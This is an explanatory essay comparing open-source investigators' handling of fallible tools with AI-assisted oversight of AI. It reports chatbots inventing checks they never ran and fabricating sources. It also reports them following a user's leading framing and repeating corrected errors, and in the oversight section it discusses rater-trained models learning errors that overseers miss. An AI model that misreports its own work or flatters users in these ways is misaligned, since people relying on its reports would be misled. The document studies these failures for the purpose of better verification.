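# How investigators catch tool errors and what that teaches AI-assisted oversight

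## Background: investigators, their tools, and people who oversee AI with AI

Open-source investigation is the practice of establishing facts from publicly available material, such as social media posts, photographs, satellite images and public records. People in the field usually call it OSINT, short for open-source intelligence. Torres Sepulveda and Yolum, in *AI for Open Source Investigation*, describe uses ranging from fact-checking to monitoring human rights and environmental abuse. Small independent groups such as Storyful, Forensic Architecture and Bellingcat pioneered the methods. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *The future of visual investigations, if we can’t trust our eyes*, those methods became widely known around the Arab Spring of 2011 and during the Syrian civil war, when reporting in person had become too dangerous. The *New York Times*, the BBC, *Le Monde* and other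 large newsrooms later built their own teams.

These organisations vary a good deal. Bellingcat's *Editorial Standards & Practices* describes an independent collective of researchers, investigators and citizen journalists. The BBC launched BBC Verify in May 2023 with about 60 journalists, and its announcement, *Explaining the 'how'*, promised that they would show audiences the checking as well as its result. The news agency AFP runs a bigger operation. Bigot (2023), who assessed it for the International Fact-Checking Network, counted 140 full-time journalists working in 26 languages. Full Fact, a British charity, checks claims by politicians and newspapers as well as material that circulates online, and its *How we fact check* requires a second researcher to review everything before publication. But all of them ask much the same questions about a picture: what it shows, where and when someone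 took it, and how it got from that person to the viewer. The answers to the last two questions make up the picture's provenance.

On 28 November 2026, the US congressman Ro Khanna posted a photograph on X of himself and his father watching a football game on television. *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026), a Lead Stories fact-check, reports that OpenAI's public verification tool detected SynthID in the picture, an invisible watermark that some companies' image generators embed in their output. This suggested that the picture was fake, but Khanna had already said that he used AI to blur some family photos visible in it for privacy. He also posted the original picture with those photos blocked out. The same tool found no watermark in that version, and a second detector, from the company Hive, rated it unlikely to be AI-generated.

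The tool correctly detected the watermark, which showed that OpenAI's software had processed the file. The mistake was to conclude from this that the scene never happened, and no one could have spotted that mistake from the tool's output alone. The second photograph was the strongest evidence, because anyone can compare it with the first. The tool's clean result on the second photograph is weaker evidence than it looks, since many fakes carry no watermark.

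A false positive is a tool's alarm on a genuine item, such as a verdict of "AI-generated" on a real photograph. A false negative is a tool's failure to flag a fake. Whether the alarm on Khanna's first picture was a false positive depends on the question. The alarm was correct if the question is whether AI software altered the file, but it was a false positive if the question is whether someone invented the scene. Sorting true alarms from false ones also requires the ground truth, meaning the correct answer, obtained by a route that does not depend on the tool under test. The nearest thing to it here was Khanna's own account plus his other version of the picture, which is decent support for a family snapshot but would be weak evidence for a war crime.

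### The investigator's tools

Reverse image search takes a picture and finds matching or similar ones elsewhere on the web. It is good at catching old footage with a new caption, which Bellingcat's *Advanced Guide on Verifying Video Content* (2017) treats as a particular concern when news is breaking. A copy from before the event shows that the footage is not of that event, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the footage is new, because a search engine covers only what it has indexed.

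Geolocation means working out where the camera was by matching skylines, terrain or buildings in the frame against satellite images and maps. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), investigators usually publish the photograph paired with a satellite view, with coloured boxes around the matching features. Both images are public, so anyone who doubts the match can check it. Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, recalled in UnHerd that when people questioned a video, he could show them his process as well as his sources. He said this openness later became common in the field.

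Investigators use chronolocation to work out when a picture was taken, and geolocation to work out where. In the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*, three staff members of the human rights organisation WITNESS list the usual clues to the time: shadows, the weather in the picture compared with weather reports, and building facades or advertisements from a particular period. Sometimes the file's metadata also includes a date. Metadata is the information that a camera or phone stores with the picture, such as the time, the device and perhaps the coordinates. It is quick to read but easy to alter, and Advocacy Assembly advises checking any location it gives against satellite or street imagery.

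Face recognition software compares a face in a picture with a collection of known faces and returns the closest matches. It gives the user a measure of resemblance, but strangers can resemble each other.

AI-image detectors work in one of two ways. Some look for a watermark, such as SynthID, that the image generator added. They miss images from any company outside the watermarking scheme. Сизов (2026), in *Система детектора дипфейків Google використана для розвінчання містифікації Макконнелла*, reported that OpenAI joined only in May 2026 and that Anthropic had not joined. Other detectors are classifiers, programs trained on labeled images to tell real from generated by statistical traces. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist who works on deepfake detection, told Columbia Journalism Review that such detectors go out of date when their training data lacks new kinds of generated images. Fact-checkers,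 including AFP's, still often rely on detectors, according to an AFP story that The Star ran as *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam* (2026). But neither kind of detector can certify a picture as real, and GIJN warns its readers not to treat the absence of an alarm as proof that a picture is real.

Investigators also use chatbots that search the web. An investigator can upload a photograph, ask where it was taken, and get an answer in seconds that would otherwise take several steps to find. But while a reverse image search returns pictures for the investigator to examine, a chatbot returns a conclusion in fluent prose, and that conclusion can change with the wording of the question. WITNESS staff writing for the Reuters Institute think this conflicts with a founding principle of OSINT, that anyone who repeats a check should be able to reach the same result. Bellingcat allows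 generative AI in research, for example to help with a geolocation, but requires a human employee to fully verify every result.

Investigators use such fallible tools largely because of the volume of material they face. More than 40 fact-checking organisations use monitoring software from Full Fact, which processes about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday, far more than their staff could read. AI has added to that volume. AI-generated falsehoods make up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks, according to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026).

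### Why people oversee AI, and why they use AI to do it

An overseer is a person who judges whether an AI system's output or conduct is correct and acceptable. Some overseers rate answers for training. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and training shifts the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The first model therefore improves when the ratings are accurate, but it also picks up any consistent bias in them.

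Other overseers evaluate models before release. They give a model difficult or dangerous tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves, and somebody has to decide whether each answer was right. Others review the work of agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as writing and running software. A reviewer may read the finished code or the record of what the agent did to produce it.

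Checking AI output gets harder as the systems improve. Few people can tell whether a long proof holds, or whether a change to thousands of lines of code has opened a security hole. People make mistakes even when checking plain facts. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online rated the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models had given to users. They could use the web. Individual ratings were correct 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote on each sentence was correct 80.6% of the time. The team at Google DeepMind also built an AI rater that breaks a sentence into its separate claims, searches for evidence on each and gives a verdict, and it scored 87.7%.

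The recruits had been screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill, so the AI rater beat a typical paid rater, which is easier than beating a Full Fact researcher. The ground truth was also a set of human judgements, "golden labels" from high-quality raters. The 87.7% score therefore measures agreement with those raters, and if they were wrong about a sentence, a correct rating counted as a mistake.

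Even with numbers like these, there are two reasons not to let the AI do the rating alone. The AI rater was weakest where its own confidence was low, and the ordinary raters did better than it in those cases. The more basic reason is that if one AI system grades another and nobody checks the grader, people have to trust the grader, and they are no better placed to do that than to trust the original system.

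Researchers have tried using AI to help people supervise AI systems, including systems that outperform their supervisors. This is usually called scalable oversight. Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also mean able to handle a large number of items, which is a different problem. An assistant here is an AI system that helps the overseer judge and that can itself be wrong. It might look up evidence, point out flaws in an answer, or do part of the rating. Proposals include critics, which are models that look for mistakes in another model's output, and debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. Results have been mixed. OpenAI's CriticGPT outperformed individual humans, but according to Jain and colleagues, people working with it did no better than the critic alone.

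### The comparison

Investigators and overseers have jobs with the same parts.

| | Open-source investigation | AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Investigator or fact-checker | Rater, evaluator or reviewer |
| What they judge | A claim, photograph or video | A model's answer or an agent's work |
| What helps them and may be wrong | Image search, detector, face recognition, chatbot | AI assistant |
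| False positive | Alarm on a real photograph | Alarm on a sound answer |
| False negative | No alarm on a fake | No alarm on a faulty answer |
| Possible ground truth | The original file, a dated earlier copy | Golden labels, a problem with a known solution |

Investigators have had more than a decade to develop habits for working with tools they only partly trust. The best known is to treat a tool's output as a lead, a reason to look somewhere, until they have evidence that another person can inspect without trusting the tool. Overseers should be able to adopt such habits if they work because of the structure in the table, but would gain false confidence if the habits depend on something specific to photographs and satellite maps. The habits may not always work for investigators either. Columbia Journalism Review describes how leading visual-investigation teams contradicted one another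 about a widely watched event, and corrections followed.

The comparison could fail in two ways, the first of which concerns ability. An investigator who doubts an image match can open the matching picture and will usually see at once whether it shows the same street. The software is useful because its index is so large, but the person is better at judging what it finds. An overseer may not be a better judge than the AI assistant. When the assistant is right more often than the person using it, as the AI rater was in the DeepMind experiment, a disagreement between them is poor evidence that the assistant is wrong. On work beyond any available expert, there may be nobody to supply the ground truth.

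The other is optimisation. Nobody tuned reverse image search to make its wrong matches persuasive to investigators, but training a model on human ratings can have roughly that effect. When raters can't tell a good answer from one that merely looks good, both earn the same reward. Jain and colleagues give misleading information and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as examples of what such feedback can reinforce. Raters mark down the errors they notice, so training tends to remove those and leave the ones they overlook. A model trained this way may make fewer mistakes than before, but a larger share of them may be the kind that people miss.

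Investigators have long experience with material made to fool them, but the forger who makes a picture doesn't also make the search engine they use to check it. An overseer's assistant may have been trained in a similar way to the model it helps to judge, and may even be the same model. Chatbots have begun to bring this problem into newsrooms. The WITNESS staff at the Reuters Institute list a model's tendency to follow the user's framing as one reason the same image can produce very different answers. An investigator who asks a chatbot to confirm a hunch about a photograph is already in a position close to the overseer's.

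## How tools go wrong in investigations

When reverse image search fails, the failure is usually obvious. It finds nothing or returns a picture of something else, and the investigator tries another route. A chatbot that fails at the same task often still gives a place, a date and some reasons. An error like this, with no visible sign of failure, is a silent error. Programmers see the same problem when code runs normally but returns a wrong number. Chatbots make silent errors in several ways, some of which leave more traces on the screen than others.

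### The Tow Center's photograph test

In August 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published a test of seven chatbots on a basic fact-checking task (*Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, Columbia Journalism Review, 2025). The chatbots were two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5 Thinking), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. The researchers gave each one ten pictures by photojournalists from prominent agencies and asked whether each picture was real, and where, when and from whom it came. A fact-checker could find all of that fairly quickly by running a reverse image search and following the links.

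An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right location, date and photographer, and 14 of the 280 queries (5%) produced one. GPT-5 did best but succeeded only slightly more than a quarter of the time. The chatbots did best on location and worst on photographer. All ten pictures were genuine, yet every chatbot labelled at least one of them AI-generated, and o4-mini-high labelled six that way.

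That standard is strict, since an answer with the right street and day still failed if it credited the wrong photographer. The sample of ten pictures was also small, and it favoured the older tool because news sites had published all of them. A picture posted from a phone an hour ago may have no earlier copy to find, and a chatbot can then help by reading road signs and vegetation. Foeke Postma, a Bellingcat researcher, found that three ChatGPT models of the time, including o4-mini-high, outperformed Google Lens at geolocation. Many of the chatbots' mistakes came from how they searched and what they concluded from the results, not just from misreading pictures.

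Some of the chatbots have a slower mode, such as "Deep Research", that runs more searches before answering. In this mode, the chatbots declined or hedged less often but did not necessarily give more correct answers. Investigators who used it therefore lost one of the few visible signs that the tool was not working well.

### Searching by description

Tools such as TinEye turn a picture's colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and look for the same fingerprint in a database. The chatbots in the Tow Center's test mostly searched the web using their own written description of the picture, which many other pictures could also fit, and refined the search as results came in.

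ChatGPT's o4-mini-high, running in Deep Research mode, mistook a photograph of a wrecked house in Azgour, Morocco, for one taken in Ukraine in the early weeks of the war with Russia. Sergey Ponomarev took the photograph for the *New York Times* after the September 2023 earthquake. It resembles an Associated Press photograph of a kitchen in Kharkiv shelled during the war. CJR points out that "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" describes both.

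The person who asked sees the name of a real war and perhaps a link to a real news story. They can check the match in seconds if the answer includes the picture that the chatbot matched to theirs, but nothing on the screen looks wrong if it gives only a place name. GPT-5 did better than the other models partly because it sometimes seemed to run a true reverse image search and then gave the addresses of pages where anyone could see the picture.

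### One bad clue

Reasoning from visual clues can work, though Perplexity got only one of the ten photographs right. That photograph showed people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, Spain, on 30 October 2024. Perplexity's Pro Search identified a number plate with the blue European Union band, stucco walls with stone or brick trim, and muddy brown water. From these clues it inferred the Valencia floods, then the date, and finally the photographer, Alberto Saiz of AP.

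Grok's Deep Research mode found many of the same clues in the same picture, but it took a "Venice Beach" shirt worn by somebody in the crowd as a sign of the location. That left Venice Beach in California or Venice in Italy. The number plate and the buildings suggested Europe, so Grok settled on floods in Venice, Italy. Each step after the first mistake was fairly sensible, but Grok used the number plate, which was good evidence for Spain, only to choose between two wrong answers. The Tow Center's researchers found that once a chatbot had the wrong location, it usually got the date and photographer wrong as well. Similarly, most of the chatbots recognised the Vatican in a picture of Pope Leo XIV from May 2025 but identified him as Francis or Benedict XVI, and then looked for the date and photographer in the wrong years.

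The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions* describes how staff at WITNESS planted misleading clues in a picture of the Valencia floods. They used an AI image editor to add a street sign in Arabic, put some of the people in military clothing, and remove the words "Guardia Civil", the name of a Spanish police force, from a rescuer's jacket. Gemini confidently placed the scene in Morocco after the 2023 earthquake and gave no hint that anyone had edited the picture. ChatGPT was more careful, naming no country and describing its answer as not definitive. But it relied largely on the sign and offered to search for flood and mudslide rescues in Arabic-speaking countries, which would have missed the original picture.

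A false timestamp had a similar effect. The WITNESS staff took a picture of a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, that had burned down in July 2025, edited it to show the building intact, and added a security-camera stamp for 15 October 2025 at 10:45 a.m. When they asked Gemini when the picture was taken, it cited the shadows and the activity in the street as support for the stamp. It mentioned the fire, the decisive evidence against the stamp, only when they asked whether the picture showed the building as it looked now. The WITNESS staff do not name the model versions, but one of their tests dates from October 2025.

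This kind of error is easier to catch than most if the chatbot lists its clues, because anyone who sees a beach shirt offered as evidence of location can discount it. A planted clue such as an Arabic street sign is harder to dismiss, because a good investigator would look for such a sign, and a list of reasons that begins with one looks like competent work.

### False verdicts of "fake" and "real"

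One of the real pictures that GPT-5 labelled AI-generated was a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza. Its stated reason was that a thorough reverse search had found no copy at any reputable news outlet or photo agency, and that such a striking scene would probably have appeared in the press. This evidence was false, because the answer listed Reuters itself among the agencies that had no copy. The argument would be reasonable if the search had been thorough. The case differs from that of Ro Khanna's photograph, which Lead Stories checked, because the watermark in that photograph did exist.

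When a chatbot wrongly judges whether a photograph is real, it gives a plausible reason, so nothing in the answer shows the error. A second check sometimes does. Tow Center researchers found that a chatbot might call a downloaded photograph AI-generated and a screenshot of the same photograph real, or the reverse. Both files show the same scene, so one of the verdicts must be wrong.

Full Fact began a trial in February 2026. Just before publishing a fact-check, its reporters asked several models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4) a neutrally worded question about the claim, then repeated it after publication. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Many of these entries cover several models. Fourteen of the 33 pre-publication entries involve a fake or edited picture or video that at least one chatbot accepted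 as real, such as an AI-generated view of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission. Only one involves the opposite error, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro said a genuine video of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated.

Those proportions are weak evidence of which way the models lean, because a fact-checking charity mostly looks at things that are false. Full Fact also counted errors without giving the number of questions, so we can't calculate an error rate. The models seem to differ, with Grok appearing in 23 of the 33 entries and Gemini 3.1 Pro in seven, but Full Fact may not have asked every model every question.

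The companies objected to the method. Google pointed out that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and it reported that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google staff tried them. But Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when published fact-checks were already available for a chatbot to find. OpenAI made a stronger objection, that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files themselves. For one AI-generated picture of a rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer described the back of a bus, and ChatGPT's described a car boot sale. Those look like answers from models that never received the picture. If so, they are still errors, but of a different kind, and a user can't tell from the answer alone which kind has occurred.

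In September 2026, Novak asked four public chatbots about a viral picture of Elon Musk balancing cutlery on a finger at a White House state dinner (*If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, 2026). The picture was an altered Getty Images photograph, and the original was easy to find online. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the picture, Copilot found too little evidence either way, and Grok called it real because the people, clothes and room all matched the documented dinner. Most of this was true, since the dinner had taken place and most of the picture was genuine, but Grok treated confirmation of the event as confirmation of the picture. Novak noticed a sign of the alteration in the picture itself, where the face of Tim Cook, across the table from Musk, was badly warped.

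A chatbot can also fail to recognise the output of its own maker's software. Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025), in *AI's blind spot*, traced a picture of a fugitive Philippine politician to a web developer who had made it with Google's image generator Nano Banana. Google's AI Mode had told users that the picture was authentic. But in a small test by NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, Google's Gemini recognised all five images from the newer Nano Banana Pro, even with their watermarks removed. NewsGuard also found that chatbots rarely warned users that they couldn't detect AI-generated content. ChatGPT did so in 2.5% of tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%.

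### Invented sources

In March 2026 a large fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station, and a video of it circulated on X with a caption that placed it in Tel Aviv. When Full Fact asked ChatGPT 5 about the clip, the chatbot answered that it matched footage the Israeli outlet N12 had first posted on 26 October 2024, and named the street in Tel Aviv. N12 can't have posted it then, because the fire had not happened yet. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) describes how the charity matched the clip to a video from the media company Vyro Media that the BBC had also used. Gemini 2.5 Pro also dated the clip to October 2024, so anyone who asked a second chatbot might have thought its answer confirmed the first.

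The date and street name made ChatGPT's answer look like the result of research. Grok gave similar detail in July 2025 about an AP photograph of a girl pleading for food in Gaza City. Dirga (2025), in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, quotes a reply that credited the picture to the Reuters photographer Rodi Said and dated it to 11 August 2014, when Yazidis were fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq. Another reply cited Reuters and "multiple fact-checks". Said did photograph Yazidi refugees in 2014, including a girl of about the same age, but Dirga went through the Reuters pictures and found none that matched. AP's library held a series from the same Gaza food queue, showing the same girl from another angle.

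So the invented part of a citation can be very small. The agency, the photographer and the refugees were all real, and only the link between them and this picture was false. A user who searches for the photographer's name will find that he exists and may stop there. The useful sign is that the replies Dirga quotes name no page where the picture appears under that credit. Another sign is that replies to different people gave different dates for the photograph. DW's *Grok gets it wrong on Gaza's malnourished kids* (2025) quotes one that dates it to 10 August, a day earlier.

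Sometimes a person invents the source and the chatbot passes it on. In a test that NPR ran with NewsGuard in July 2026, Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) explains that pro-Russian websites had spread a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it couldn't find official confirmation. A working link doesn't guarantee a real source either. In Full Fact's trial, one of the Gemini models claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and cited links to fake news articles as evidence.

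### Invented accounts of the work

Copilot produced the most elaborate failure in the Tow Center's test. The researchers uploaded a screenshot showing the aftermath of an earthquake in Myanmar. The screenshot had no camera metadata, but Copilot's report listed metadata supposedly extracted from the file. It also listed reverse image searches on Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex, an analysis with Bellingcat's Shadow Finder tool, and a search of US Copyright Office records. The report concluded that John Smith had taken the picture on 23 June 2025 at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow.

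The conclusion was so absurd that nobody looking at the picture would accept it, but the account of the method was much more convincing. If the same report had ended with a town in Myanmar and a plausible name, it would have looked like better work than most human fact-checkers have time to do. An attentive user could then have caught only the reference to metadata, and only by knowing that the screenshot had none.

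An AI agent's summary of its own work often includes checks that it reports having run. A model can write about a search as easily as anything else, whether or not the search took place. For anyone overseeing the agent, a log that the surrounding software writes each time a search runs is much better evidence.

Other invented checks are easier to expose. Novak (2026), in *That Photo of Donald Trump Kissing Natalie Harp Has One Big Problem*, asked Claude about a viral picture of the president and an assistant on a golf course. Claude leaned towards "real", partly on the grounds that the hands and fingers were anatomically consistent. But one of the assistant's hands appears to have six fingers. Novak couldn't prove that the picture was fake, since someone might have sharpened a blurry original with software that added the finger. Either way, Claude's description of the hands was wrong, and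 readers could check it by counting the fingers in the picture.

### Answers that follow the question

WITNESS staff showed Gemini a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv. Gemini identified it correctly when they asked a neutral question. But when they said they had read that the picture came from the Los Angeles fires and asked for confirmation, Gemini placed the scene in Los Angeles and described it as a recognisable photograph of a recent major incident there.

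The first answer about the same picture was right, so the mistake can't be due to the picture being too hard to identify. The wording of the question is the obvious explanation, but this is a single pair of answers, and WITNESS staff found that a chatbot's output on the same picture could change from one day to another. Repeating each question many times would have shown how much of the difference was chance.

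Users may find this error the hardest to notice because the answer agrees with what they already believed. They have little reason to ask again, and they never see the correct answer the tool gives to a neutrally worded question.

Chatbots sometimes reject the false premise of a leading question. NPR and NewsGuard tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them. They asked two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR doesn't name the model versions, but the chatbots were those publicly available in mid-July 2026.

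That result is newer than the Kyiv test and much larger, but it concerns written claims. NewsGuard had already published fact-checks of all 15 stories, so a chatbot with web access had something to find. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more mistakes where reliable sources are scarce. They are often scarce for an unfamiliar photograph, and the user's suggestion may be the most specific information the model has. NPR's average also combines the two kinds of question, so it doesn't show how much difference the leading wording made.

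Questioning a chatbot's answer is not a reliable way to test it. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence again, and he told NPR that the second answer is usually better. But Grok never corrected its wrong answer about the state dinner picture when Novak questioned it, and Gemini had accepted a false suggestion about Kyiv.

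### Errors that return after a correction

On 23 July 2025 Omar al-Qattaa, a photographer for AFP, photographed a malnourished two-year-old, Yazan, in the Shati refugee camp in Gaza City. The French newspaper *Libération* put one of the pictures on its front page. Grok's replies to users on X misidentified it as a picture from Yemen in 2016, and some users accused the newspaper of manipulation. The answer was easy to check. Lusa (2025), the Portuguese news agency, found the AFP original by reverse image search, and the Belgian broadcaster VRT needed only what it called a simple Google search, according to Eurovision News Spotlight's *The Gaza hunger crisis*. Grok gave the same false place and year for AP's pictures of the boy, which the US senator Bernie Sanders had posted. Atkinson (2025), in *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot*, traced the rumours to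 Grok's replies.

By the end of July several fact-checks had appeared. On 2 August al-Qattaa photographed Mariam Dawwas, a nine-year-old in Gaza City whose weight had fallen from 25 kilograms to nine. Grok identified her as Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen in October 2018. This time Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament who had posted the picture, was accused of spreading disinformation. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) reports that when Grok was challenged, it first replied that it relied on verified sources. It later corrected itself, but the next day it again told users that the picture came from Yemen.

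The same thing had happened with the girl in the food queue. After other users objected, Grok posted the right photographer, date and city at 2.59am on 28 July. At 9.18 the next morning, it said the girl was confirmed to be Yazidi.

Louis de Diesbach, who studies the ethics of technology, told AFP that explaining a mistake to a chatbot changes neither its training data nor its alignment, the later stage of training that shapes which answers it favours. A correction may affect the rest of that conversation, but the next person to ask gets an answer from the unchanged model.

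It is less clear why Grok answered Yemen and Iraq in the first place. Adam Berry, an AI researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, suspected its published instructions, which told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Diesbach blamed the political leanings of Grok's owner. Neither explanation covers Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, which also placed the Dawwas photograph in Yemen even though Mistral trains it partly on AFP's own articles. The cause may be that the older pictures of famine had been online for years, while AFP's was a few days old. CJR offers a similar guess about why the chatbots' answers favored earlier popes over Leo.

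A user therefore can't tell from a chatbot's apology what it will answer tomorrow. The second round of Full Fact's trial shows that lasting corrections tend to come from published fact-checks. After the charity published its articles, every model that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window changed its answer. In several other cases, models cited Full Fact when they corrected themselves, having found the fact-check online. This helps people who ask a week later, but not an investigator working on a new picture, because no one has written the fact-check yet.

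Tools sometimes gave wrong answers even after the correct ones had been published. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept labelling the footage of the market fire as AI-generated. Grok had falsely quoted New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, as saying that Britain had "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact's article appeared, Grok corrected the quotation but wrongly added that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

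## A lead is not evidence

Chatbots in Full Fact's trial often corrected their answers once the charity had published a fact-check. The fact-checker has to start earlier, with an unchecked item and perhaps a chatbot's guess about it. Investigators treat such a guess as a lead, using it to decide where to look next but not what to conclude. Only evidence that others can inspect, such as a dated earlier copy of a picture or a satellite image of the same street, should change their conclusion.

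One search can produce both a lead and evidence. When a reverse image search ranks a picture first, the ranking is a lead. The picture becomes evidence when someone opens it and compares it with the item in question. Similarly, a chatbot's coordinates are a lead, and the street view at those coordinates may be evidence. A rough test is to remove the tool from the account of the investigation and see whether the conclusion still stands.

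A lead needs checking even when it turns out to be right. On 28 February 2026, the first day of US and Israeli attacks on Iran, a strike hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab, and a video of the aftermath spread on X. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) collects Grok's replies to people who asked about the video. On 1 March, some replies said it showed a Taliban attack in Peshawar in 2014, and others said it showed an attack on a school in Kabul in 2021. Later that day, other replies said the video came from Minab and was a 100% match. Minab was correct, but all three answers sounded equally sure, so users who got the right one had no better reason to believe it until they looked up the news agencies it named.

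A chatbot's answer can also be partly right. In June 2025, NPR (2025) asked chatbots about pictures that supposedly showed the war between Israel and Iran. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said that one picture was not from that war, but they attributed it to the wrong military operations. Confirming that the picture was not from the war would not show that either attribution was correct.

The rule that a lead is not evidence is stricter than probability theory requires. If a detector is right nine times in ten on a certain kind of picture, its verdict on another picture of that kind should shift anyone's opinion somewhat, even if they can't inspect the reasons. Investigators mostly don't count the verdict because they rarely know how accurate the detector is on pictures like the one in front of them, and because a reader who doubts the verdict can only run the detector again. But when someone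 has measured the error rate on similar items, ignoring the verdict discards information.

### From a lead to a conclusion

Published guidance largely agrees on how to follow up a lead. The *Verification Handbook* (2014), edited by Craig Silverman for the European Journalism Centre, advises journalists to establish whether they have the original of a picture or video, who uploaded it, when it dates from and what place it shows. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), from the UN Human Rights Office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, is meant for material that may end up in court, so it puts more weight on preserving copies and logging how investigators obtained them.

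Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University observed a related habit, lateral reading, in professional fact-checkers. When the fact-checkers came to an unfamiliar website, they soon left it to search for what other sources had written about it. A chatbot user can do the same by opening a new tab to check the answer against other sources, rather than spending much time on how convincing it looks.

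Put together, the procedure for a picture or video runs roughly as follows:

1. Find the original, or the earliest copy available. Open whatever the tool cited and compare it with the item.
2. Find out who made it or first posted it, and what interest they have in how people read it.
3. Establish the date from something other than the caption.
4. Establish the place by geolocation.
5. Look for other material on the same event, such as footage from another angle. Wesolowski, a fact-checker at the German broadcaster DW, gives readers the same advice.
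6. Write down each step, including the searches that found nothing, so that somebody else can repeat it.

The WITNESS staff writing for the Reuters Institute think the last step matters more now that AI can fabricate citations as well as pictures. People who spread falsehoods can imitate the look of an investigation and refer to "exclusive sources", but they can't easily supply a trail of evidence that holds up when a stranger checks it.

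Material that seems to confirm a claim needs the same checks as the claim. During the 2026 war, an X post claimed to show satellite images of an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone strike. DW found that the pictures showed a US naval base in Bahrain. The "before" image matched a Google Earth capture from February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles, and the "after" image was AI-generated. Iran had in fact attacked the Bahrain base, and genuine satellite images showed the damage. An investigator trying to confirm that attack could have relied on the fake and still reached a true conclusion.

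### The Minab cemetery photograph

On 2 March 2026 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of machines digging rows of graves in a cemetery. He wrote that the graves were for more than 160 girls killed at the Minab school. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) recounts that some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora labelled the picture AI-generated. Shashank Shekhar Jha, an Indian lawyer with a large following, wrote on X that it showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, counted more than 600,000 views of his post.

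Chatbots made matters worse. The AI Incident Database's *Minab Hermud Cemetery* page reports that both Gemini and Grok gave false origins for the authentic photograph. Gemini placed it in Turkey in 2023, and Grok placed it in Jakarta in 2021. The sources they cited did not support these answers, and challenging the answers produced more wrong ones.

Anyone who opened those sources could see at once that they did not support the answers. The answers could still be true, since a photograph could come from Jakarta even if a chatbot cited the wrong page for it. Grok's source for the school video did not support its answer either. When a user asked for proof of the Peshawar story, Grok linked to a 2014 NBC News broadcast, and Chandra found that the broadcast footage looked nothing like the viral clip. Grok then replied that the crowds, the smoke and a silver car all matched exactly. Comparing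 the two videos took about a minute and showed that this was wrong.

Reverse image search gave the first real reason to doubt that the cemetery photograph showed Turkey or Jakarta. Alt News used it to trace the photograph to Araghchi's post, and also found the picture on the Reuters website, dated 2 March 2026. A striking picture of mass graves from 2021 or 2023 would probably have left older copies online, so these findings made both locations unlikely without ruling them out.

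The credit line on the Reuters copy named the Iranian Foreign Media Department and the West Asian News Agency. Both copies therefore led back towards Iranian officials, who had an obvious interest in the picture, so the Reuters copy was not independent confirmation. Distribution by a news agency also doesn't prove that a picture is authentic. That same month, Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *Fact check*, described how AI-generated pictures from an agency called SalamPix had fooled international newsrooms, including their own at DW.

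Matching the location showed that Araghchi's photograph was not from Turkey or Jakarta. Alt News compared a photograph of the burial site, posted by Iran's embassy in India, with a Google Maps view of the Minab cemetery, and published the two together. Strictly, this located only the embassy's picture, but the result also applies to Araghchi's because both show the same site, which readers can judge for themselves.

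Matching the scene to a cemetery doesn't establish its date. Human Rights Watch (2026) used satellite images for that. An image from 1 March showed that workers were preparing the soil in a single plot, and by 4 March rows of fresh graves filled the upper half of that plot. This ruled out 2021 and 2023. Together with a video of the digging that Iran's state news agency published on 2 March and photographs of the funerals a day later, the satellite images also ruled out the claim that AI had invented the scene. The satellite images are the strongest evidence here because they came from the American company Planet Labs and Iranian officials had no control over them.

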